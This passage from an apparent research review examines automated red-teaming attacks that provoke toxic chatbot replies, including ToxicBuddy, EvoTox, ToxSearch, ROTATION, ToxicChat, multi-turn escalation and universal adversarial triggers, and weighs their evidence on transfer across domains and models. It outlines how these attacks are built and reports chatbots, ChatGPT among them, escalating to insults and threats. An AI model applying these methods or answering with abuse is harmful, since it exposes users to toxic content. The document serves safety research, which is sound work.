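Neither test isolates the domain, so the argument that the generator may fail in a new one rests on what it has learned. Some of what ToxicBuddy's generator learned is obviously tied to its source. In one version of the attack, Si and colleagues made the generator start its messages with one of the 30 most common three-word openings among the successful messages. Eight of the openings drew toxic replies, and of those, three name the /pol/ board, one names Donald Trump and one is a stock phrase about Islam. A question about what /pol/ thinks would be baffling in a conversation about films, and an operator could easily filter it out.

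The other three openings are ordinary beginnings of questions that would fit almost any conversation. They drew more toxic replies, with average toxicity scores between 0.88 and 0.99, compared with 0.52 to 0.77 for the openings that name the board. This is weak evidence against the idea that the most domain-specific wording caused most of the toxicity, because the generator may have completed an ordinary opening with a political subject, and the averages may be based on few messages.

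Prompts can also fail because they have the wrong form. Si and colleagues sent the unfinished passages from RealToxicityPrompts to the three unfamiliar chatbots. The non-toxic passages drew toxic replies at most 0.23% of the time. Even the toxic passages drew them only 1.10% to 5.33% of the time, a lower rate than ToxicBuddy's messages on every chatbot.

Vocabulary may also be a cause, and researchers have studied it most directly in word-substitution attacks, where the attacker replaces words in an ordinary input with similar ones until the model makes a mistake. The replacements usually come from an embedding space built on general text. *A Textual Adversarial Attack Scheme for Domain-Specific Models* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that such attacks work well on models trained on general text but much less well on models trained for a particular domain.

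In an embedding space trained on general text, for example, the neighbours of "positive" might include "favourable", but in a medical laboratory report a positive result means that the test found something. An attack generator that takes substitutes from the general space would therefore choose words that nobody in the field would write, and miss those that a specialist model treats as similar.

Moving from a general model to a specialist one changes both the domain and the victim, so the drop alone doesn't prove that vocabulary is the problem. Better evidence comes from Dong and colleagues, who built a second embedding space from text in the victim's own domain and let the attack choose words from both spaces. This significantly improved its results against domain-specific models. Some of the improvement came from another change they made, a wider search for good combinations of substitutes,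 and their attack was aimed at text models in general, not at provoking abuse. But if vocabulary limits an attack that changes a few words, it could well limit a generator that has learned to write like the users of one forum.

### Success against variety

The retest's duplicates are an extreme case of a trade-off between attack strength and variety that also appears in Si and colleagues' results. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which compares each generated message with the others and counts shared word sequences, so a lower score means more variety. To strengthen the attack, they sorted the training messages into 100 clusters by meaning and kept only the clusters that had drawn the most toxic replies. Separately, they tried setting the first two or three words of each message in advance. The table gives the results on TwitterBot, with Self-BLEU for two-word sequences.

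| Version of ToxicBuddy | Non-toxic-to-toxic rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 clusters | 23.47% | 0.413 |
| Top 75 clusters | 25.43% | 0.456 |
| Top 50 clusters | 27.67% | 0.477 |
| Top 25 clusters | 37.67% | 0.515 |
| Common two-word openings | 19.57% | 0.545 |
| Common three-word openings | 32.60% | 0.615 |

As the training data shrinks from 100 clusters to 25, the success rate rises by 14 points and the messages become more alike. Two-word openings also made the messages more repetitive, but less successful. Success evidently depends on which messages the generator narrows down to, not just on how similar they are.

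Si and colleagues point out that the right balance between success rate and variety depends on the user. An attacker would prefer the higher success rate, while someone auditing a chatbot learns more from varied failures. Variety also helps anyone who wants to use the generator in a new domain, because a wider range of messages is more likely to include some that suit the new setting.

However, narrowing the training data did not hurt transfer across models. The version trained on 25 clusters beat the original on all three unfamiliar chatbots, with rates of 4.03%, 10.57% and 10.43%. Si and colleagues chose those clusters using only TwitterBot's replies, so the chatbots must share some weaknesses. It is less certain that the narrower version would also do better outside politics, because it learned from fewer kinds of message.

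### What the theory of domain adaptation can explain

There is a well-known theoretical result on what happens when a model moves to a new domain. Ben-David and colleagues published it in 2010 for classifiers, meaning models that assign a label to each input. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) uses it in a form equivalent to this:

*e(h, T) ≤ e(h, S) + ½ d(S, T) + λ*

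Here *h* is a classifier from some family of possible classifiers, such as all networks of a given design. *S* is the source domain, where it was trained, and *T* is the target domain, where someone wants to use it. The terms mean the following:

- *e(h, S)* and *e(h, T)* are the shares of inputs that *h* labels wrongly in each domain.
- *d(S, T)* measures how different the inputs are. Take any two classifiers from the family and find how often they disagree with each other in each domain. Then ½ *d* is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair can produce.
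- λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in the family can achieve. It is large when no one rule suits both domains.

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of source inputs, the largest gap is 20 percentage points and λ is 3%. Its error in the target domain is then at most 28%.

ToxicBuddy writes messages instead of labelling them, so the result applies only by analogy. A classifier that predicts whether a message will draw a toxic reply from a particular chatbot would need to learn much the same things as a generator of successful messages. If the classifier were trained on /pol/ and then used on a film forum, the first term would reflect how well it predicted toxic replies on /pol/. The second would grow if the film forum used different words and kinds of sentence. The third would grow if the same message tended to draw abuse in one setting and a harmless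 answer in the other.

The analogy also distinguishes a change of domain from a change of victim. If the same messages go to a new chatbot, the inputs are the same, so *d* is zero. Only the correct labels change, because the new chatbot replies differently, and the bound can account for this only through λ. ToxicBuddy's weaker results on the three unfamiliar chatbots are an example. A new domain can raise both *d* and λ. Neither term measures how often a generator repeats itself.

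The bound can't show that an attack will fail in a very different domain, because it limits the error only from above. If the largest gap in the example were 90 points instead of 20, the bound would allow a target error of up to 98%, but the real error could still be 5%. A small divergence doesn't ensure success either, because λ may still be large. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) therefore concludes only that a good source classifier "might perform well" on a target domain with low divergence.

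Failure can follow from λ alone. By definition, no classifier in the family has a total error below λ, so

*e(h, T) ≥ λ − e(h, S)*

With λ at 60% and a source error of 5%, the target error must be at least 55%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David as saying that when λ is large, we cannot expect training on the source domain alone to produce a good classifier for the target. But estimating λ usually takes labelled examples from the target domain. For a dialogue attack, that means sending messages in the new domain and scoring the replies, and anyone who has done that can count how often the attack works without estimating λ.

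According to *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), the divergence may be hard to estimate because this requires searching over every pair of classifiers, and the bounds are practical only when each input has one fixed label. A chatbot that samples its replies can break this condition by answering the same message abusively one time and politely the next.

### Searching for prompts instead of imitating them

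Newer attacks rely less on a fixed collection of old successes. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvoTox, which adjusts its prompts to the victim model's replies. It starts with a potentially harmful question, which a second language model rephrases in five ways, each meant to draw out a different kind of toxicity (racist, homophobic, sexist, insulting or general). The victim model answers all five, and the Perspective API scores the answers for toxicity. The rephrasing that drew the highest-scoring answer starts the next round, provided that answer scores at least as high as the answer to the previous prompt. A full search takes ten rounds.

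Corbo and colleagues used their attack method, EvoTox, on four safety-trained models, ranging in size from Mistral 7B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Its prompts drew replies with significantly higher toxicity scores than random questions, standard datasets of harmful requests and existing jailbreaks did. To check the automatic scores, the researchers asked 30 psychologists and psychotherapists to rate a sample of replies from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Replies to the original questions averaged 1.6, and replies to the evolved prompts averaged 4.5.

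Racist rephrasings succeeded most often against Llama 3 and Mistral, making up as much as about 32% of the successful prompts. Homophobic rephrasings succeeded most often against Vicuna and DeepSeek-V3, making up as much as about 30%. An even split would give each kind 20%, so subject does seem to matter, but models differ in which subject they are most vulnerable to. Corbo and colleagues ran a new search against each model, so their results show that the procedure works widely, but not that any particular prompt does.

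ToxSearch (Shelar and Desell, 2025) evolves a population of prompts by rewording and combining them. Its most reliable edits were small word substitutions. Unlike the attacks Dong and colleagues studied, it has a language model suggest words to fit each sentence, which may make it less dependent on a general vocabulary.

The search can still get stuck on one subject. Early versions kept the population at a fixed size, quickly converged on a single topic and failed to find toxic replies. Narrowing the data raised ToxicBuddy's success rate, but the researchers already knew that the clusters they kept were effective. A search that settles on one topic too early may never reach the effective ones. Shelar and Desell therefore let the population grow and set the standard for the best group relative to the highest score so far, so that several topics could survive together.

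*Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) went further by dividing the population of prompts into groups of similar ones, each limited in size. Over five runs, the highest toxicity score was about 0.73, against 0.47 for the version without groups, and the prompts covered more topics. This suggested that variety could make attacks more successful rather than less.

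A stricter comparison did not confirm the gain. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) ran each method seven times, with about 1,000 scored prompts per run. They included RainbowPlus, which looks for successful prompts in every cell of a predefined grid of risks and attack styles. The highest scores did not differ significantly among the three methods, and the grouped version had the lowest median. Seven runs per method could easily be too few to detect a moderate difference, but a jump from 0.47 to 0.73 no longer looks typical.

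They also found that which method produces more varied prompts depends on how variety is measured. RainbowPlus produced prompts that were further apart in meaning, while the grouped search produced more separate, tight clusters. This difference could affect transfer across domains, since many tight clusters give an attacker several specialised attacks, while widely scattered prompts give a broader but thinner selection. Both 2026 studies attacked only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, so neither tested transfer of any kind.

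### Moving evolved prompts to other models

In the 2025 ToxSearch experiments, Shelar and Desell tested transfer across models. They took 437 prompts that had evolved against Llama 3.1 8B and sent each one once to six other models. Replies from Llama 3.1 8B had an average toxicity score of 0.342. The averages for the other models were 0.240 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.208 for Mistral 7B, 0.189 for both Phi-3.5 Mini and Gemma 2 9B, and 0.158 and 0.193 for two smaller Llama 3.2 models. These averages were 30% to 54% lower than the original, and five of the six were lower by about 40% or more.

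The Llama 3.2 models refused far more often than the rest. They gave refusals or other invalid answers to 25.6% and 43.9% of the prompts, compared with 5.7% for the original victim and at most 1.1% for the other four. Family resemblance therefore offered the attacker little help, and differences in safety training probably explain part of the loss. (The paper's conclusion describes transfer as strongest within the Llama family, but its own figures point the other way.)

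Selection may explain some of the apparent loss. ToxSearch scores each prompt once as it evolves, and the target model's replies are partly random. Shelar and Desell kept the prompts with the best scores, and when a prompt appeared more than once they kept its highest score. Some of those scores were probably high by chance, and the prompts would have scored lower on a second attempt even against the original model, Llama 3.1 8B. Sending all 437 prompts to that model again, and comparing the new scores with those from the other models, would remove most of this bias.

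The scores are also low in absolute terms. The average was 0.342, so most of these prompts would have fallen short of Si and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 even on the model they evolved against. A few held up well on the other models, where top scores ranged from 0.399 to 0.543. All seven models are small, open and released in 2023 or 2024, so the figures reflect an earlier generation of safety training. Every model received the same 437 questions, so the experiment, like ToxicBuddy's test on unfamiliar chatbots, varied the model under attack but not the subject matter.

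## Attacks that adapt to the conversation

ToxicBuddy, EvoTox and ToxSearch send messages that the attacker has prepared, so the attacker also chooses the subject. ROTATION, an attack built by Ren and colleagues, instead starts with the message the user was about to send and changes some of its words, taking the earlier turns into account. The subject then comes from the conversation, which should make the attack less dependent on any one domain.

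Their example shows both the idea and a weakness. Two people are already trading insults, and one asks why having an opinion should earn such abuse. DialoGPT's reply is rude but doesn't count as malevolent. ROTATION rewrites the question so that the user asks why their own opinions are always stupid, and DialoGPT replies that the user is stupid. The subject is still the user's opinions, but the edit itself introduced the insult, and the dialogue was hostile before the attack began.

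### How ROTATION edits a message

Ren and colleagues treat the attack as a constrained Markov decision process, a series of choices made to maximize reward within set limits. The state after *t* rounds of editing is the pair (*C*, *x̂*ₜ), where *C* is the earlier conversation and *x̂*ₜ is the current version of the user's message. In each round, for every token, the editor either keeps it, replaces it, deletes it or inserts another. It stops when it keeps every token or reaches a maximum number of rounds. A maximum of two rounds worked best.

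The reward depends on whether the victim model's reply is malevolent, according to a classifier. That verdict covers the whole message, so a second network learns to estimate how much each edit contributed. The limits are meant to keep the edited message close to the original:

- **Same meaning.** The similarity between numerical representations of the two messages should be at least 1.0.
- **Fluency.** The average negative log-probability of the words, which is lower for more natural text, should be at most 5.834.
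- **No added malevolence.** The classifier's malevolence score for the edited message, minus its score for the original, should be at most 0.

These thresholds are the scores of the unedited messages in the labelled dialogues. A similarity of 1.0 is practically impossible once any words have changed, so the limits can't all be strict. During training they act as penalties, and the editor learns to maximise

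*J*ᵣ − λ₁(1.0 − *J*₁) − λ₂(*J*₂ − 5.834) − λ₃*J*₃

where *J*ᵣ is the expected total reward, *J*₁ to *J*₃ are the expected totals for similarity, fluency and added malevolence, and later rounds count for less in each total. The λs are weights that training adjusts. Breaking a limit costs something, but a large enough reward can make up for it.

On the labelled dialogues, the finished attack met the fluency limit but broke the limits on similarity and malevolence. Its edited messages scored 5.787 for fluency, their average similarity to the originals was 0.787, and their malevolence score rose by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human raters judged only 63.4% of the edited messages to be consistent with the originals.

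Training has two stages because querying a large victim model is slow. In the offline stage, the program takes messages from the labelled dialogues, makes random edits and reverses the sequence of edits, so that a deletion becomes an insertion. This produces many examples of edits that lead from a scrambled message to a real one. In the online stage, the editor attacks DialoGPT and learns from its replies.

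### What the edits achieve

With one attempt per message, ROTATION had a distinct attack success rate of 28.43% on the labelled dialogues and 17.70% on the second, unlabelled set from Twitter, higher than ToxicBuddy's on both. When human raters labelled a sample from the first set, ROTATION's rate rose to 35.6%, but its lead over ToxicBuddy fell from about 16 points to 13.

Ren and colleagues also tested versions of ROTATION that omitted one training stage, and others trained on different mixtures of examples. They present these tests as checks on the design, but the results also help explain why the attack works. The table gives results on the labelled dialogues. The gain is the distinct success rate minus the 9.18% for unedited messages.

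| Version | Distinct success rate | Gain, in points | Added malevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolent and non-malevolent examples in equal numbers | 9.98% | 0.8 | 0.062 |
| Offline stage only | 12.20% | 3.0 | 0.125 |
| Online stage only | 5.55% | −3.6 | 0.192 |
| Standard ROTATION | 28.43% | 19.3 | 0.285 |
| One non-malevolent example per 100 malevolent ones | 31.09% | 21.9 | 0.323 |
| Random word replacement | 10.40% | 1.2 | 0.384 |

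Both training stages matter. Without the offline stage, the attack did worse than sending the original messages.

Among the versions with the offline stage, those whose edits added more malevolence succeeded more often. The version that came closest to respecting the third limit gained less than a point. Much of ROTATION's success therefore seems to come from making the user's message more hostile.

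Hostility isn't enough by itself, though. Random replacement, which swaps in words from a list of hateful and offensive terms, added more malevolence than ROTATION but gained only 1.2 points. ROTATION must also be learning where such words are likely to draw a toxic reply from DialoGPT. The earlier turns may help it do this, but Ren and colleagues didn't test an editor without access to them, so it's unknown how much adapting to the conversation helps.

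Repeated attempts make the methods harder to distinguish. After 18 attempts, ROTATION's distinct success rate was 93.87%, but random replacement had reached 48.79%. By then ROTATION's messages were also less similar to the originals, with a similarity of 0.620 and added malevolence of 0.550. Ren and colleagues give no 18-attempt rate for unedited messages, so there is no baseline to subtract from these success rates.

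### How general the gain is

The single-attempt results do have baselines, and subtracting them gives a better idea of how well the attack works when the dialogues or the victim model change.

| Dialogues | Victim model | Unedited messages | ROTATION | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | DialoGPT | 9.18% | 28.43% | 19.3 |
| Unlabelled | DialoGPT | 8.58% | 17.70% | 9.1 |
| Labelled | Alpaca | 10.35% | 14.58% | 4.2 |
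| Labelled | Vicuna | 12.96% | 14.40% | 1.4 |

ROTATION lost about half of its gain on the second set of dialogues and most of it on Alpaca and Vicuna, two 7-billion-parameter chatbots it had not trained against. The 1.4-point gain on Vicuna could easily be noise, and Ren and colleagues report no significance test for either chatbot. ROTATION thus depended more on the victim model than on the choice between the two dialogue sets.

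Whether changing the dialogues also changed the domain depends on where the dialogues came from. To build the labelled set described in *Detecting and Classifying Malevolent Dialogue Responses*, Zhang, Ren and de Rijke (2020) collected three million two-person Twitter conversations from 2015 to 2017 and chose 6,000. They picked 2,000 for their similarity to a list of 850 abusive words and phrases, 2,000 at random, and 2,000 because a classifier was unsure whether they were malevolent. Crowd workers then found malevolent messages in 3,661 of the 6,000.

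Both sets therefore come from Twitter. Their communities are similar, and neither set represents a professional field. They probably differ in hostility, because Zhang and colleagues looked for abuse, while Ren and colleagues describe the unlabelled set only as covering diverse topics. This could explain why the gain was larger on the labelled set. The two baselines are less than a point apart, so hostile dialogues hardly changed DialoGPT's replies to unedited messages. But they may contain more material that an editor can use, as in the example about stupid opinions.

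The scorer is another possible explanation, since Ren and colleagues trained it on the labelled set and it may recognise malevolence better there. Its categories are also broad. Zhang and colleagues count jealousy, asking for a password and a flat statement of disinterest as malevolent, so some of the attack's successes may not be toxic replies.

Ren and colleagues also don't say whether they reran ROTATION's online stage on the second set of dialogues, which was unlabelled. The offline stage used the labelled set. If they did rerun the online stage, the gain of 9.1 points shows only that the procedure can be repeated. If they didn't, the gain is evidence that a trained editor still works on new dialogues from the same platform.

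Testing on mixed subjects can't show whether ROTATION depends on the subject unless the results are broken down by subject. If 30% of the labelled dialogues were about politics, and ROTATION succeeded in 60% of those and 15% of the rest, the overall rate would be 28.5%. That is almost exactly the observed figure, even though the attack in this example depends heavily on politics. The published averages are equally compatible with an attack that works the same way on every subject, so they can't support Ren and colleagues' contrast between ROTATION and attacks that depend on a domain.

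### Steering a whole conversation

ROTATION takes the earlier turns as given and changes only the latest message. An attacker who takes part in the conversation from the beginning can shape the history too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots*, built an attack of this kind and named it ToxicChat. (It has nothing to do with the dataset of the same name.)

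Some sequences of five ToxicBuddy messages, sent within one conversation, ended in a toxic reply even though each message had previously failed to draw one. In one example, DialoGPT answered the opening question as if it were about a sports team and kept talking about coaching even when the next question named Donald Trump. It later compared the team to a dumpster fire. When the last question mentioned Jews, DialoGPT reused part of that phrase as an insult, which scored 0.666 for toxicity. The same question sent alone drew a reply that scored 0.341.

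The chatbot was by then responding partly to its own earlier words. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding, from a chatbot version of the Gopher language model, that offensive replies early in a dialogue tend to lead to more of them later. But the conversation history can also make a reply milder. The reply to the question about Trump scored 0.450 when the question was sent alone and 0.175 in the conversation, where DialoGPT was still talking about a coach.

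To automate the attack, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of DialoGPT on 1,000 artificial conversations. Each was made of ten unrelated online comments, ordered from least to most toxic so that the model would learn to escalate. The fine-tuned model then talked to a victim model for five turns. When the victim was another copy of DialoGPT, it gave at least one toxic reply in 42% of conversations, compared with 10% when the attacker's training comments were in random order.

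Much of that difference came from the attacker's own language. Its messages had an average toxicity score of 0.355 after training on the ordered comments and 0.087 after training on the random ones. A non-toxic message drew a toxic reply in only 13% of conversations with ordered training and 7% with random training. With 100 conversations per test, that 6-point gap could be chance. Another version, trained on non-toxic messages paired with toxic replies, was milder (0.186) than the ordered version but still drew a toxic reply in 37% of conversations, so the attacker didn't have to be as hostile as the ordered version.

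Chen and colleagues then tried the attack on three other chatbots, starting each conversation with a sentence that had led to toxicity before. For comparison, they sent offensive messages written by crowd workers and messages from a dataset of inoffensive conversations.

| Victim model | ToxicChat, any toxic reply | ToxicChat, toxic reply to a non-toxic message | Offensive human messages, any toxic reply | Inoffensive conversations, any toxic reply |
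|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-small | 67% | 11% | 76% | 0% |
| BlenderBot-large | 34% | 10% | 24% | 2% |
| DialoGPT-large | 65% | 12% | 3% | 0% |

ToxicChat clearly elicited toxic replies more often than ordinary conversation did. On BlenderBot-small, however, plain offensive messages did so even more often. The 3% for DialoGPT-large is probably a mistake, because the same table gives 6% for toxic replies to non-toxic messages alone, and those replies are only part of the total.

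The selected opening sentences came from conversations with DialoGPT, and they helped the attack most against models in that family. They raised the rate of toxic replies by 24 points on DialoGPT-large, 7 on BlenderBot-small and 1 on BlenderBot-large. A safety filter removed most of the toxic replies, but the attack still succeeded in 2% to 10% of conversations when it used ordinary openings.

### Sentences that look safe alone

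Chen and colleagues' best-known result comes from 500 conversations between ToxicChat and DialoGPT, started with random sentences from Reddit. They found 205 different openings that led to a toxic reply at some point, but only 37 of them drew a toxic reply when sent alone. A test that looked at one message at a time would have missed the other 168, or 82%.

This is good evidence that single-message tests miss toxic conversations, but weaker evidence that the history caused the toxicity. The 205 sentences only opened the conversations, and a later message from ToxicChat may have caused the toxic reply on its own.

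A five-turn conversation also gives the victim model five chances to be toxic, instead of one. The openings drew a toxic reply 18% of the time when sent alone. If the history had no effect and every reply independently had the same 18% chance of being toxic, about 63% of five-turn conversations would still contain at least one toxic reply. A fairer test would compare each conversation with five messages sent separately, or send the same final message with and without the earlier turns.

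Newer systems show a similar gap between single messages and conversations for harmful content. *Defending Against Multi-Turn Distributed Intent*, a post that introduces a defence called TurnGate, reports attack success rates above 96% against state-of-the-art commercial models when attackers spread a harmful aim over several turns. Each message looks safe because it reveals only part of the aim, which is a different mechanism from a chatbot picking up a hostile tone.

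### Conversation history in newer assistants

Research on conversations of several turns has covered harmful content much more than abuse. The clearest recent evidence on abuse comes from *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, in which Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) fed ChatGPT 4.0 real disputes one turn at a time and tracked its responses. According to a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, *Λίγα με το ChatGPT γιατί ξέρει ποιος είσαι και πού... μένεις* (2026), these were transcripts of filmed arguments over parking spaces. ChatGPT began with irony, then moved on to personal insults and threats as the argument continued. Some of its language was more aggressive than that of the people in the dispute.

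*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* attributes this to two conflicting aims. Developers train models to avoid rudeness in general, but also to imitate human conversation, in which people often answer rudeness with rudeness.

The set-up was unusual because ChatGPT was taking part in somebody else's quarrel. Dan McIntyre, co-author of an earlier study of ChatGPT and impoliteness, told Ta Nea that he wasn't sure ChatGPT would produce such language outside these narrow conditions. Marta Andersson of Uppsala University praised the study but said it doesn't prove that the model will turn abusive just because a user is aggressive. OpenAI told Euronews (2026) that the conversations used GPT-4o, a model it no longer offers. The result shows that safety training did not eliminate this behaviour in one widely used assistant, but current models may behave differently.

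Ordinary conversations provide more realistic but less controlled evidence. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of real conversations from five chatbot platforms, contains toxic assistant replies in 3.0% to 5.8% of conversations and toxic user messages in 6.8% to 9.7%, depending on the toxicity classifier. It also reports that assistants' toxicity mirrors users' within each platform, based on the correlation between their average scores in each conversation. These averages don't show who was toxic first, and a request to translate an insult or write a violent scene could raise both scores even if neither side is hostile.

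*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests longer conversations using real exchanges of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean but a later one broke one of the benchmark's requirements. Those requirements cover undesirable behaviour in general, so not all the cases are abuse. The paper also cites a finding that models do 39% worse on tasks, on average, when the instructions arrive over several turns. Some failures in long conversations may therefore reflect a general difficulty in handling them and have little to do with hostility.

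Several studies show that conversation history affects whether models produce harmful content. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) tested three assistants with the same harmful aim, either in a single request or over a simulated conversation. All three gave much more harmful replies in the conversations, including models that had seemed robust to the single request. Because the aim stays the same, this comparison is better evidence than the 82%, although a conversation still gives a model more chances to fail.

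Longer conversations help an attacker only up to a point. In *MUSE* (2025), an attack's success rate rose with the number of turns and levelled off at three to five. The five victim models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old. *MEEA* (2025) followed 100 conversations in which the attacker's messages stayed mild. Most began with low toxicity, but in some the replies' toxicity scores approached or exceeded 0.8 in later rounds. Because *MEEA* studies jailbreaks, those scores may partly reflect the material the attacker wanted rather than abuse directed at the user.

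### Subject or style

These results suggest that attackers can use conversation history to elicit harmful content across domains. An attacker can work gradually toward many different aims without being hostile.

The case is less convincing for abuse. The ChatGPT study is good evidence that abuse doesn't require a sensitive subject, since a parking space isn't one, but every conversation in the study was a quarrel. ROTATION gained most when its edits added malevolence, and ToxicChat drew far more toxic replies when it had learned to escalate. Similarly, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that the kind of toxicity in a prompt often carried over into the reply within single exchanges. It analysed only a small selection of highly toxic replies, so it can't show how often a hostile prompt leads to one.

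On this evidence, an attack that uses context to provoke abuse depends mostly on the style of the conversation instead of its subject. This is still a kind of domain dependence if a domain is a community, because communities differ in how their members talk to each other. An attack that relies on an existing quarrel might work equally well in discussions of films and politics on a hostile forum, but fail with both subjects in a bank's customer service chat, where the attacker would have to supply all the hostility.

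None of these studies varied subject and style separately. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), which tests models in Singapore's languages, presents them with hateful messages, either alone or after two examples of toxic replies. Researchers could adapt this design to compare domains by using hostile and neutral conversation histories of equal length, each in a version about films and a version about politics. If a hostile history raised the rate of toxic replies by 10 percentage points on both subjects, that would suggest that hostile context works as an attack across domains. If it raised the rate by 20 points on politics and 2 on films, the subject would still matter a great deal.

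## Triggers designed to work on any message

ROTATION and ToxicChat fit their messages to the conversation, whereas a universal trigger is a fixed piece of text that the attacker finds in advance and adds to whatever the user was going to write. The poisoning experiments also used triggers, but on models whose training data the attacker had tampered with. Here the attacker doesn't alter the model. If a fixed text can provoke abuse on any subject, then domain knowledge can't always be the main cause of abusive replies.

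### Why the search favours text that ignores the subject

The idea comes from Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Write *x* for a message from some collection, *a* for the added text, *f* for the model and *y* for the output the attacker wants. The loss *L* is large when the model is far from producing *y*. The best trigger is

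*a*\* = arg minₐ Eₓ[*L*(*y*, *f*(*a*; *x*))]

where Eₓ is the average over all the messages. An ordinary attack leaves out the average and minimises the loss for a single message, so it can exploit anything in that message, including its subject. A universal trigger can't, because the same text has to work on the next message too.

Suppose the collection covers five subjects equally. One candidate trigger relies on the message being political and succeeds on 90% of political messages but only 5% of the rest, for an average of 22%. Another works independently of the message's content and succeeds on 40% of messages in every subject. The search will select the second. But if political messages made up 60% of the collection, the first candidate would average 56% and be selected instead. A trigger is therefore universal only for the messages the attacker averaged over.

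Wallace and colleagues found a limit of fixed triggers when they attacked models that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence did follow, each of the five best one-word triggers cut accuracy from about 90% to below 2% in all three models tested. Triggers meant to make the models answer "it follows" mostly failed. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models rely on the words the two sentences share, and no fixed text can share words with every pair.

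### A trigger can bring its own subject

For text generation, the researchers looked for a trigger that would make GPT-2 write racist text whatever the user had typed. They found one made of six nearly nonsensical tokens. With this trigger, 63% of 100 samples from the smallest GPT-2 contained an explicitly racist statement, as did 58% of samples from a version three times the size. The trigger includes the name of an ethnic group, but that name alone led to explicit racism in only 2% of samples. GPT-2 had no safety training, so these rates belong with the other historical results.

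The averaging argument doesn't fully explain this success. In later experiments, Wallace and colleagues left the user's messages out of the search and optimised the trigger alone to make thirty handwritten racist statements likely. The resulting trigger worked about as well. A trigger that makes racist output very likely on its own may still work when a message about films is added, simply because the trigger changes the subject.

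Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, offer some support for this. They compared the trigger with several sets of sentences using GPT-2's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for a text. The trigger was closer to racist text, including the statements it was meant to produce, than to sentences about climate change or positive sentences about ethnic and religious groups. Shared words could explain some of this closeness. They also replaced the trigger's last word, the name of the group, with each of 100 random English words, and only five of the resulting triggers produced problematic text.

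Triggers for other subjects were less reliable. Subhash and colleagues examined triggers meant to produce anti-vaccination and flat-Earth text, and both sometimes produced text arguing the opposite. They cite an earlier finding by Heidenreich and Williams that triggers for niche topics tend to be weaker than those for broad ones. A trigger's success may therefore depend heavily on the subject of the output and hardly at all on the subject of the user's message. Domain knowledge could still matter, since a trigger can only make a model produce kinds of abuse the model has learned to write.

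### Triggers that read naturally

A near-nonsense string is easy to filter out, and nobody could plausibly say it to a voice assistant. Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, tried to solve both problems for dialogue. They ran 100 ten-turn conversations between two copies of DialoGPT, in which one copy attacked on the third turn.

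Their first change was to the objective, where they added a term for how probable the trigger is as ordinary language:

*F*(*a*) = Σ log *P*(toxic text | *a*) + Σ log *P*(each word of *a* | the words before it)

In the second, more drastic change, they cut the trigger to a single token and gave it to the attacking chatbot along with the conversation so far. The chatbot wrote ten candidate messages, and the attacker sent the most toxic one. The message now fits the conversation, although the token is still universal.

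Mehrabi and colleagues measured naturalness by perplexity under the language model GPT-2. Text that the model finds less probable has higher perplexity. Ordinary DialoGPT conversation scored about 39. The original kind of trigger scored about 10 million, the version with the language term about 10,000, and the single-token version about 160.

The two more fluent attacks succeeded about as often as the original. Human raters judged that all three drew a toxic reply about 20% of the time. Two of three toxicity classifiers ranked the more fluent attacks above the original, while the third ranked the original highest.

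The single-token attack messages were themselves hostile, however, with an average toxicity score of 0.61, and the replies averaged 0.21. When the attacker sent the *least* toxic of the ten candidates, the messages averaged 0.10 and the replies 0.11, and the attack was the weakest tested. "Imperceptible" therefore means only that the messages are fluent, and a filter that scores the user's messages for toxicity would probably catch many of them.

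A further test suggests that the trigger often wasn't the only cause of toxic replies. Mehrabi and colleagues masked it in the attack messages and had DialoGPT answer again. Toxic replies fell by 75% for the most toxic messages and by 71% for the original nonsense triggers, so a quarter or more of the toxic replies remained without the trigger. Masking made no difference for the least toxic messages. These percentages are based on small counts, because most conversations contained no toxic reply even before masking.

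The experiment also varied the subject while keeping the victim model fixed, which few of the studies so far have done. Half of the conversations opened with a sentence on a neutral topic from a Wikipedia-based dataset, and half with one from Reddit on a more sensitive topic. The attacks worked as well or better on the neutral topics. With 50 conversations per source and a success rate near 20%, each half would contain only about ten successes, so a difference of 10 percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Still, the attacks should have done clearly worse on the Wikipedia topics if they had depended on politics or race coming up first.

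### Transfer fails between models but not between subjects

A trigger aimed at a safety-trained assistant has to work as a jailbreak. In 2023, Zou and colleagues adapted the 2019 method for this and reported that triggers found on open models also worked on other models, including commercial ones. Many people took this to mean that such triggers would work on any model as well as any message.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that belief on 13 open models. Developers had trained six of them (from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families) for safety with preference optimisation, through DPO or a related method, but not the other seven. Meade and colleagues searched for each trigger on 25 harmful instructions and made three triggers for each source model or group of models. They used Llama-Guard to label replies as harmful or harmless.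 They report the gain, the share of instructions answered harmfully with the trigger minus the share without it, and count negative gains as zero.

Triggers transferred unevenly across models. Those found on Vicuna worked on Guanaco-7B, and those from two of the three source groups transferred to some extent to MPT-7B-Chat. OpenChat-3.5 was resistant even though it had no preference optimisation. The average gain was zero on Llama2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling.

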